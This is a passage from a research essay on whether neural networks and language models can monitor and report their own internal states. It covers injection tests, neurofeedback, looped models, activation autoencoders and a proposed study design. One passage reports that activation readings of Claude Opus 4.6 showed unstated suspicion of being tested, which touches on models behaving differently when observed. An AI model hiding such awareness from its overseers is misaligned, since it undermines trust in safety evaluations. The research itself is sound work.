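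There is no evidence that the models represent that state. Singh and colleagues give the example of a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations become unusually large. The rule would detect many injections correctly and would meet Level 5 in the same narrow sense as the thermostat that reads its own switch. A model that detects an injection but names the wrong concept may be doing something similar. In replications on open models, those that guessed wrong tended to name common, concrete words such as "apple".

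Training can make detection much more reliable. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) reports that a model with 7 billion parameters learned to name briefly injected concepts that were not used in training. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) uses a model trained to detect injections to check that its test can find the ability where it exists. That model scored a d′ of 5.15 on new patterns, where d′ is the distance, in standard deviations, between the signal on trials with an injection and on trials without one. This corresponds to 99.5 per cent hits with 0.5 per cent false alarms, whereas 20 per cent hits with the same false alarm rate would score about 1.7. However, training on this task may create a special-purpose detector, so a high score does not show that the original model could introspect.

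### Predicting labels made from the model's own state

In a neurofeedback test, a model predicts a measurement of its own activations. The name comes from experiments in which people see a live reading of their brain activity. In 2025, Ji-An and colleagues had a language model read short sentences describing behaviour, such as telling a baby that you love her or hate her. They measured its activations along a chosen direction and used the measurements to divide the sentences into two groups. After seeing sentences labelled with their group, the model predicted the label of a new sentence better than chance.

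A model could succeed by working out what the sentences in each group have in common. If one group mostly describes kind acts and the other cruel ones, it can sort new sentences without consulting its activations. Singh and colleagues found that simple classifiers given only the initial numbers for each word, before any layer had processed them, did at least as well as the model. They also created labels from an arbitrary direction that did not match the meaning of the sentences, and the models' accuracy fell almost to what they would get by always guessing the more common label. These results show that the original success did not require introspection. They are weaker evidence that the models cannot introspect, because a model might be able to report some aspects of its state but not an arbitrary direction.

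In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (February 2026), Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues tested whether models could predict measurements of their own activations. They gave models questions with false hints, such as a claim that New York is the capital of France. They then decoded the model's activations at many layers and points in its reasoning, and counted how often each answer appeared. In the France example, the counts gave a low, medium or high score for "Paris" and another for "New York". After seeing 30 labelled examples, the model had to predict its own scores for other questions.

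Guessing at random would be right 33 per cent of the time. The models did better, but so did classifiers that Singh and colleagues gave only the subject of the question and the false answer, here "France" and "New York":

| | Llama, true answer | Llama, false answer | Gemma, true answer | Gemma, false answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model predicting its own scores | 46% | 54% | 48% | 42% |
| Classifier that sees two names | 50% | 55% | 57% | 50% |

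The classifiers learned from far more than 30 examples, so the comparison was unequal. The result shows that the names alone contain enough information to explain the models' accuracy, but not that the models used that information.

Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues report two results that are harder to explain by the text. On questions where the scores of Llama and Gemma differed, each model predicted its own scores better than the other model's. When the researchers planted the false answer in Gemma's activations without changing the text, Gemma predicted a high score for that answer in 47 per cent of cases, up from 17 per cent. Planting an unrelated answer had little effect.

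The planting experiment shows that the predictions depend on the state, but they may do so without self-monitoring. Suppose Llama has learned a lot about a city. That knowledge could strengthen the city in its activations and also make it seem a likely answer when Llama predicts the score. Llama would then predict its own scores better than it predicts Gemma's, without representing its own state. Planting the city could have the same effect.

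The two research teams also use different standards. Singh and colleagues demand analysis of the model's internals. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues accept that confirming a second-order mechanism requires such analysis, but they call their results supportive evidence of monitoring. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) report in their survey, *Metacognition in LLMs*, that researchers have no agreed definition of metacognition in language models.

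### Tests on models that loop

As far as is publicly known, most of the models in these experiments are ordinary transformers, which recur only through their text and stored activations. A change injected two thirds of the way through the layers can affect only the last third of the layers, at that token or any later one, unless the model writes something about it. A looped transformer passes its state back to earlier layers, so it has more chances to detect the change.

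Chen, Liu and Shao (2026), in *Loop as a Bridge*, tested whether the looped Ouro models could detect injected concepts. They followed Lindsey's method with 50 concepts and 64 trials per concept, used between one and eight loops, and tried injecting in each loop. Models with more loops had higher detection rates after false alarms were subtracted. But extra loops after an injection did not help the models recognise it, since detection was better when the injection came close to the last loop, and the models' ability to name the concept improved only when the injection came in the last loop itself.

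Wang and Reid (2026) offer a possible explanation in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*. When they changed a concept in only the second of Ouro's four loops, the change initially took effect, but later loops often restored the original answer from the text. Changing the concept in loops two to four switched the answer in 38 per cent of trials, compared with 21 per cent for the second loop alone. An early injection may therefore have mostly disappeared by the time the model answers. In that case, Chen and colleagues' result would reflect how well Ouro corrects disturbances more than how well it monitors them. A monitor in such a model would have to record the disturbance before the loops removed it.

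Wang and Reid also planted new concepts in three models and checked whether the concept became the word the model was most likely to report:

| Model | Kind | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ouro, 2.6 billion parameters | Looped, trained to give an answer after every loop | 31% of concepts |
| Huginn, 3.5 billion parameters | Looped, trained only on the final answer | None of 97, even among the 100 likeliest words |
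| Qwen3.6, 27 billion parameters | Ordinary transformer | None |

Huginn did much better when the researchers replaced a concept it was already about to name. The replacement was among its five most likely words in 98 per cent of trials. Wang and Reid suggest that Ouro can report new concepts because its training requires a readable answer after every loop. This is plausible, but the three models differ in many other ways, and only one succeeded.

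This test is also easier to pass than Lindsey's because Ouro doesn't have to detect that anything was planted. It only has to report the planted word, which it could do by turning the pattern directly into a word. That would satisfy the grounding criterion but not the fourth one.

Neither study tested a model that is recurrent in time. A pure state-space model would be a useful case because earlier tokens can affect later ones only through its state. Researchers could plant a concept in the state at one token and ask the model about it 50 tokens later, while recording how much of the planted pattern remained.

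### Checking reports from outside

Researchers can check a model's self-report against an independent reading of its activations. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a language model to produce such readings. The first copy receives an activation from the original model and describes it in words. The second receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the activation. Training rewards descriptions that make the reconstruction accurate:

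score = 1 − (average squared error) / (variance of the activations)

A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and always guessing the average activation scores 0. The trained systems scored 0.6 to 0.8, so their descriptions left out 20 to 40 per cent of the variation.

To test one description, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 write the second line of a rhyme whose first line ended in "grab it". The description mentioned "rabbit" before the model began the second line. The researchers edited the description to refer to a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference between the two to the model's state. The model changed its rhyme as intended in about half of the attempts, so the description had captured something that the model used.

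The descriptions usually get the theme right but can invent details, for example by naming a particular king when the text mentions only his dynasty. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trust claims more when they recur across neighbouring tokens. A high reconstruction score does not rule out invented details, because the second copy can learn to ignore them.

This method is oversight rather than self-monitoring, because the two copies read the activations from outside and the original model never receives the description. It can still reveal gaps in what a model reports. In safety tests of Claude Opus 4.6, some descriptions indicated that the model suspected it was being tested, though it had not written this. Such descriptions were more common in tests than in ordinary use, and became rarer when the researchers made the tests more realistic.

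The same comparison could make failed injection trials more informative. If the outside description mentions bread but the model reports detecting nothing, the concept was in the state but missing from the model's report. If neither mentions bread, the pattern may have faded before the model answered, or the outside description may have missed it. Measuring the pattern directly in the activations would help distinguish these cases.

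## Designing a study that can identify the level

No experiment so far has shown that an ordinarily trained recurrent network tracks its own performance. Song and colleagues' network declined bets sensibly, but its evidence differed from trial to trial. Phua's agent had a working confidence signal because Phua built one in. A study that avoids both problems needs five steps:

1. Train small networks with a built-in monitor and others that cannot have one, and check that the method tells them apart.
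2. Give a network the same input many times and vary only its internal noise.
3. Find a signal that predicts the network's errors, change it and check that behaviour follows.
4. Compare the network with controls that test simpler explanations.
5. Repeat the work with new starting weights and other architectures, then move to larger networks.

Researchers test their method on the known-answer networks first because failing to find a monitor is weak evidence that none exists until they know how often the method detects one that is present.

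### Networks with a known answer

Suppose a network has to judge whether a stimulus moves left or right, and may decline to answer. Researchers could train three versions:

| Version | What controls declining | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Monitored | A unit trained to predict whether the network's own answer is wrong | Monitor |
| Input-only | A separate feedforward network that sees the stimulus but not the state | No monitor, because it can track only difficulty |
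| Disconnected | The same as input-only, plus an error-predicting unit that affects nothing | No monitor, because the network does not use the signal |

An ordinarily trained network cannot serve as a negative case, since it may have developed a monitor of its own.

Suppose a method flags 90 per cent of networks that have a monitor and 20 per cent of those that don't. If one ordinary network in ten has a monitor, then among 1,000 ordinary networks the method flags 90 correctly and 180 wrongly, so a third of its positive results are right. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 2 per cent raises that share to 83 per cent.

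A monitor in a labelled unit is also easier to find than one spread over many units. *InterpBench* (2024) suggests a way to make the test more realistic. It is a collection of 86 transformers trained to contain known circuits, nearly all based on small programs. During training, the researchers swapped an intermediate value from one run into another, in both the network and the simple algorithm it was meant to follow, and rewarded the network for responding as the algorithm did. They also trained the parts of the network with no counterpart in the algorithm. The same approach could give a recurrent network a known "doubt" variable without fixing which units carry it.

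Methods for comparing dynamics need similar checks. *Dynamical similarity analysis can identify compositional dynamics developing in RNNs* (2024) tested three similarity measures on simulated attractors, where the researchers knew the right answer, before applying them to trained networks.

### One stimulus, a thousand times

*Alpha-band phase modulates perceptual sensitivity by changing internal noise and sensory tuning*, a study of human vision, relies on the principle that if people respond differently to identical stimuli, the difference must come from internal noise. In a network, researchers can add the noise themselves, but they must add it after the input, because noise in the input changes the stimulus.

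Song and colleagues took their task from a monkey experiment in which this check was possible. In *Representation of Confidence Associated with a Decision by Neurons*, Kiani and Shadlen (2009) had two monkeys judge the direction of moving dots, with a sure option like the network's. The monkeys were also more accurate when they declined the sure option than when it wasn't offered. This was true even on trials that repeated exactly the same dots, so the difficulty of the stimulus cannot explain that result.

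Now suppose a network sees one stimulus 1,000 times with different internal noise. It would answer 700 runs correctly if it had to answer them all, and it declines 200. If d of the declined runs would have been errors, its accuracy on the other 800 is

(500 + d) / 800

If the network declines trials at random, about 30 per cent of the declined trials would have been errors, so d is about 60 and accuracy on the trials it answers stays near 70 per cent. If it declines only trials it would have got wrong, d is 200 and accuracy rises to 87.5 per cent.

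To interpret the results in between, suppose the network's evidence on each run is 0.52 plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and it answers correctly when the total is above zero, which happens 70 per cent of the time.

| How the network declines | Errors among the 200 | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Only when it would have been right | 0 | 62.5% |
| At random, or by the difficulty of the stimulus | 60 | 70% |
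| When its evidence is closest to zero | 92 | 74% |
| When a second, equally noisy reading most contradicts its answer | 126 | 78% |
| Only when it would have been wrong | 200 | 87.5% |

A reliable result of 74 per cent would therefore support Level 3, although it is much closer to 70 than to 87.5. We would expect this result from a network that declines when its own evidence is weak. A result of 78 per cent would suggest that the network uses information beyond the signal that produced its answer, as in Fleming and Daw's account of confidence. A result near 87.5 per cent would suggest that most errors arise very late, for example because noise disturbs the output after the network has settled on the right answer.

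The 74 and 78 per cent figures depend on the assumed noise. In a real network, researchers can calculate the first benchmark directly by counting the errors among the 200 runs with the smallest gap between the scores for "left" and "right".

### How many trials are enough

Kiani and Shadlen could not find out what a monkey would have answered on a trial it declined, so they compared separate groups of trials. With a network, researchers can replay a declined run with the same noise, block the option to decline at the output, and record the answer. They then know exactly how many errors each group contains.

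If the network declined blindly in 1,000 runs, the 200 declined runs would include about 49 to 71 errors in 95 per cent of experiments. Accuracy on the rest would then be 68.6 to 71.4 per cent, so 74 per cent would be well above the range. The next table gives the approximate number of trials needed for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference from blind declining, with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate. Without replay, half of the trials offer the option to decline and half do not.

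| True accuracy on answered runs | Trials with replay | Trials without replay |
|---|---|---|
| 71% | 4,100 | 73,000 |
| 72% | 1,000 | 18,000 |
| 74% | 260 | 4,400 |
| 78% | 60 | 1,000 |

A thousand trials with replay are therefore enough to detect an effect of two percentage points, but not an effect of one point. Distinguishing 74 per cent from 78 per cent takes about 340 trials, if the benchmark of 74 per cent is right.

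The noise should be similar to the noise in the network's training. Strong noise can push the state into regions it never normally reaches, where even a working monitor may fail. The strength of the noise should also stay the same across runs. If some runs received much stronger noise than others, a unit that detected unusually large activations would predict errors without tracking the decision.

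### Changing the signal

Researchers can also use the replayed runs to look for the signal. Because the stimulus is the same, any unit or direction that separates right runs from wrong ones must reflect the network's internal processing. The search should cover every step up to the answer. Zylberberg and Shadlen (2025), in *A population representation of the confidence in a decision*, found that shortly before a monkey reported its choice, neurons involved in that choice carried information about whether it was correct.

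If the search finds a doubt signal, shuffling its values between runs is a particularly clean test of whether the network relies on it. The values no longer match the runs they came from, but the signal keeps its usual range and the network should still decline about 200 times. If the network relies on the signal, accuracy on the answered runs should fall from 74 per cent back to 70. Phua ran a similar check, replacing the self-model's values with shuffled ones or noise, and confidence stopped predicting errors in both cases.

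Researchers should then raise and lower the signal in small steps. The number of declined runs should rise and fall with it, while forced answers stay the same. Changes of the same size in random directions should have much less effect.

If the forced answer changes too, the signal may be part of the decision. That would not rule out Level 3, because a network can derive its confidence from its decision signal. Evidence from brains is mixed on whether confidence is separate from the decision. Kiani and Shadlen found that the same neurons represented both a choice and certainty about it. By contrast, *A task-independent neural representation of subjective certainty in visual perception* describes animal experiments in which silencing other brain areas reduced or disrupted confidence without affecting accuracy. A study that accepted only a separate monitor as Level 3 would miss networks that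 work like Kiani and Shadlen's neurons. In those networks, researchers can look for the connection that makes the network decline when evidence is weak, and block it without changing the evidence.

### Controls

Each control should have everything the studied network has except the feature in question:

| Control | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Feedforward network that receives the whole stimulus at once | The result does not need recurrence |
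| Network of the same size with no monitor | Extra units help, whatever they do |
| Monitor trained on random targets | Extra training signals help, whatever they teach |

Xie used the last two kinds, and the agent with larger cells did best in the harder environment.

A control also has to be able to do the task. In another of Phua's experiments, an agent with a memory workspace chose the right action 91 per cent of the time, while an ordinary recurrent agent and a feedforward one were right about 15 per cent of the time, close to chance. The other two agents never received the cues, which came only through the workspace, so the comparison could not show whether a workspace is better than ordinary recurrence. In the declining task, researchers should adjust the noise until every network would answer about 70 per cent of runs correctly.

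Research on animals suggests further controls. *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* (Subias, Katsu and Yamada, 2024) discusses response competition, in which an animal declines because no answer attracts it strongly, not because it has judged its chances of success. If so, a better reward should make it answer more readily. Apes and macaques did not show this pattern when they could look for hidden food before choosing. Researchers have also let animals bet after they answer, so that betting and answering no longer compete, and a network could do the same. Researchers could also test whether a network's declining carries over to a new task, since a network that had only learned which stimuli to avoid would have to learn again.

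### Repeating the result and scaling up

Researchers who run many trials on one network learn only about that network. To learn what a kind of training produces, they need to test many networks trained that way. Even if 20 out of 20 networks show the signal, as many as 14 per cent of networks trained in the same way could still lack it. One of Phua's 20 agents failed to develop useful confidence even though it had a self-model and direct training.

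Comparisons between designs need even more runs. Phua notes that 20 networks per group give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 0.9 standard deviations. Detecting the difference of 0.62 that Xie observed would take about 41 networks per design, and detecting the difference of 0.15 would take about 700. Training this many networks is practical if they are small. The 2024 study of dynamical similarity trained 72 recurrent networks and 64 state-space models for every condition.

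Two networks may both have a monitor but implement it differently, so researchers should decide in advance what counts as the same result. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines when two explanations of networks are equivalent and proves that similarity between the networks' internal representations can help establish equivalence. A looser standard is enough for placing networks at a level. The monitoring signal must pass the same tests in each network, whichever units carry it.

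Researchers should train new known-answer networks at each larger size, because a method that works on 16 units may fail on 1,000. Looped language models are a natural next step. Huginn starts from random numbers, so its internal state varies between runs on the same text. But the state usually settles, which may erase those differences before the model answers. If every run gives the same answer, researchers will have to add noise in later loops.

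### What would count for and against each level

| Level | Counts for it | Counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State feedback | Changing the state changes later states while all available inputs stay the same | Later states depend only on inputs the network can still access |
| 2. Gated control | The state sets what the network keeps or uses, and holding the gate constant removes this control | The gate follows the input, whatever the state |
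| 3. Performance estimate | Declined runs of one stimulus contain more errors than answered runs, and shuffling the signal removes the difference | Declining is blind to errors once the stimulus is fixed |
| 4. Self-prediction | After a disturbance, a signal forecasts the state better than the present state and expected input do, and behaviour gets worse without the forecast | A copy of the present state works just as well |
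| 5. Self-report | Changing a state changes the description to match while the text stays the same | The description stays the same, or changes in the same way after any disturbance of that size |

A result in the last column counts as evidence only if the same method succeeded on networks of similar size for which the answer was already known. It also applies only to the behaviour tested. For example, a network that declines without using self-monitoring might still use an estimate of its progress to decide when to stop.

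### Where to put the effort

Three existing research agendas could contribute to such a study, although each has a different purpose.

ARC aims to explain networks completely. Of the three approaches, only this one could rule out a monitor by accounting for everything a network does, including on inputs that nobody tested. The unfinished work on AlgZoo shows how hard this is to do. In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's executive director describes two bets: that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, and that finding one for a neural network is not much harder than training the network. He thinks the first is very likely true but gives the second less than even odds. He gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete, and says there is a good chance that a failure would become clear within 6 to 12 months.

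Those odds are for explaining powerful models. Explaining a 16-unit network that can decline is a much smaller goal, and even a partial explanation that traces every path into the output for declining could help.

In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, Butlin, Long and colleagues (2023) derived a checklist of 14 indicator properties from several theories of consciousness and proposed that a system with more of them is more likely to be conscious. One property is monitoring that separates reliable perceptions from noise, which is close to Level 3. Another is a predictive model of the system's own attention. They look at how a system works because AI can learn to imitate human behaviour while working very differently. *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025) presents the method as a way to adjust estimates of how likely a particular system is to be conscious.

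Researchers can apply checklists to today's largest models without explaining every part, and checklists direct attention to mechanisms that might matter. But naming a mechanism does not show how to find it, and some indicators are very easy to meet. In 2023, for example, Butlin and colleagues considered recurrence clearly present in existing systems. The theories also disagree and, as *AI and Consciousness* (2026) points out, sometimes imply contradictory markers. In *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues combined indicators with different degrees of belief in the theories. Their illustrative probabilities that current language models are conscious ranged from below 0.01 to about 0.8. They treat this range as showing how much the assumptions matter, not as a measurement. Identifying a level of self-monitoring avoids most of this dispute.

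Readable architectures make a network's workings clear from the start. *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks* (2026) begins with weights that carry out a known algorithm and restricts training so that the network stays related to that algorithm. Researchers then know where to look for a signal and can change it immediately, but they may find only what they built. Sanyal (2026), in *ReCoN-Ipsundrum*, tested small agents with a hand-designed loop that prolongs a response to a stimulus. Disabling the loop reduced this persistence by 20 to 28 per cent, but Sanyal accepts that the result is partly circular because the loop was there to produce persistence. A comparison between agents was more informative, showing that a lasting internal signal did not change behaviour much until something connected it to action. After touching a hazard, an agent with only the loop stayed cautious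 for 5 steps, while one whose loop also fed simple emotion-like variables into its choices stayed cautious for about 90.

Work on identifying levels should start with readable architectures, which take few resources to study and provide the known answers needed to score other methods. The next step should be to fully explain the smallest ordinarily trained networks that can decline, because networks with built-in monitors cannot show what training produces by itself. Checklists are more useful for choosing which mechanisms to look for in large models than for deciding whether a model has them.
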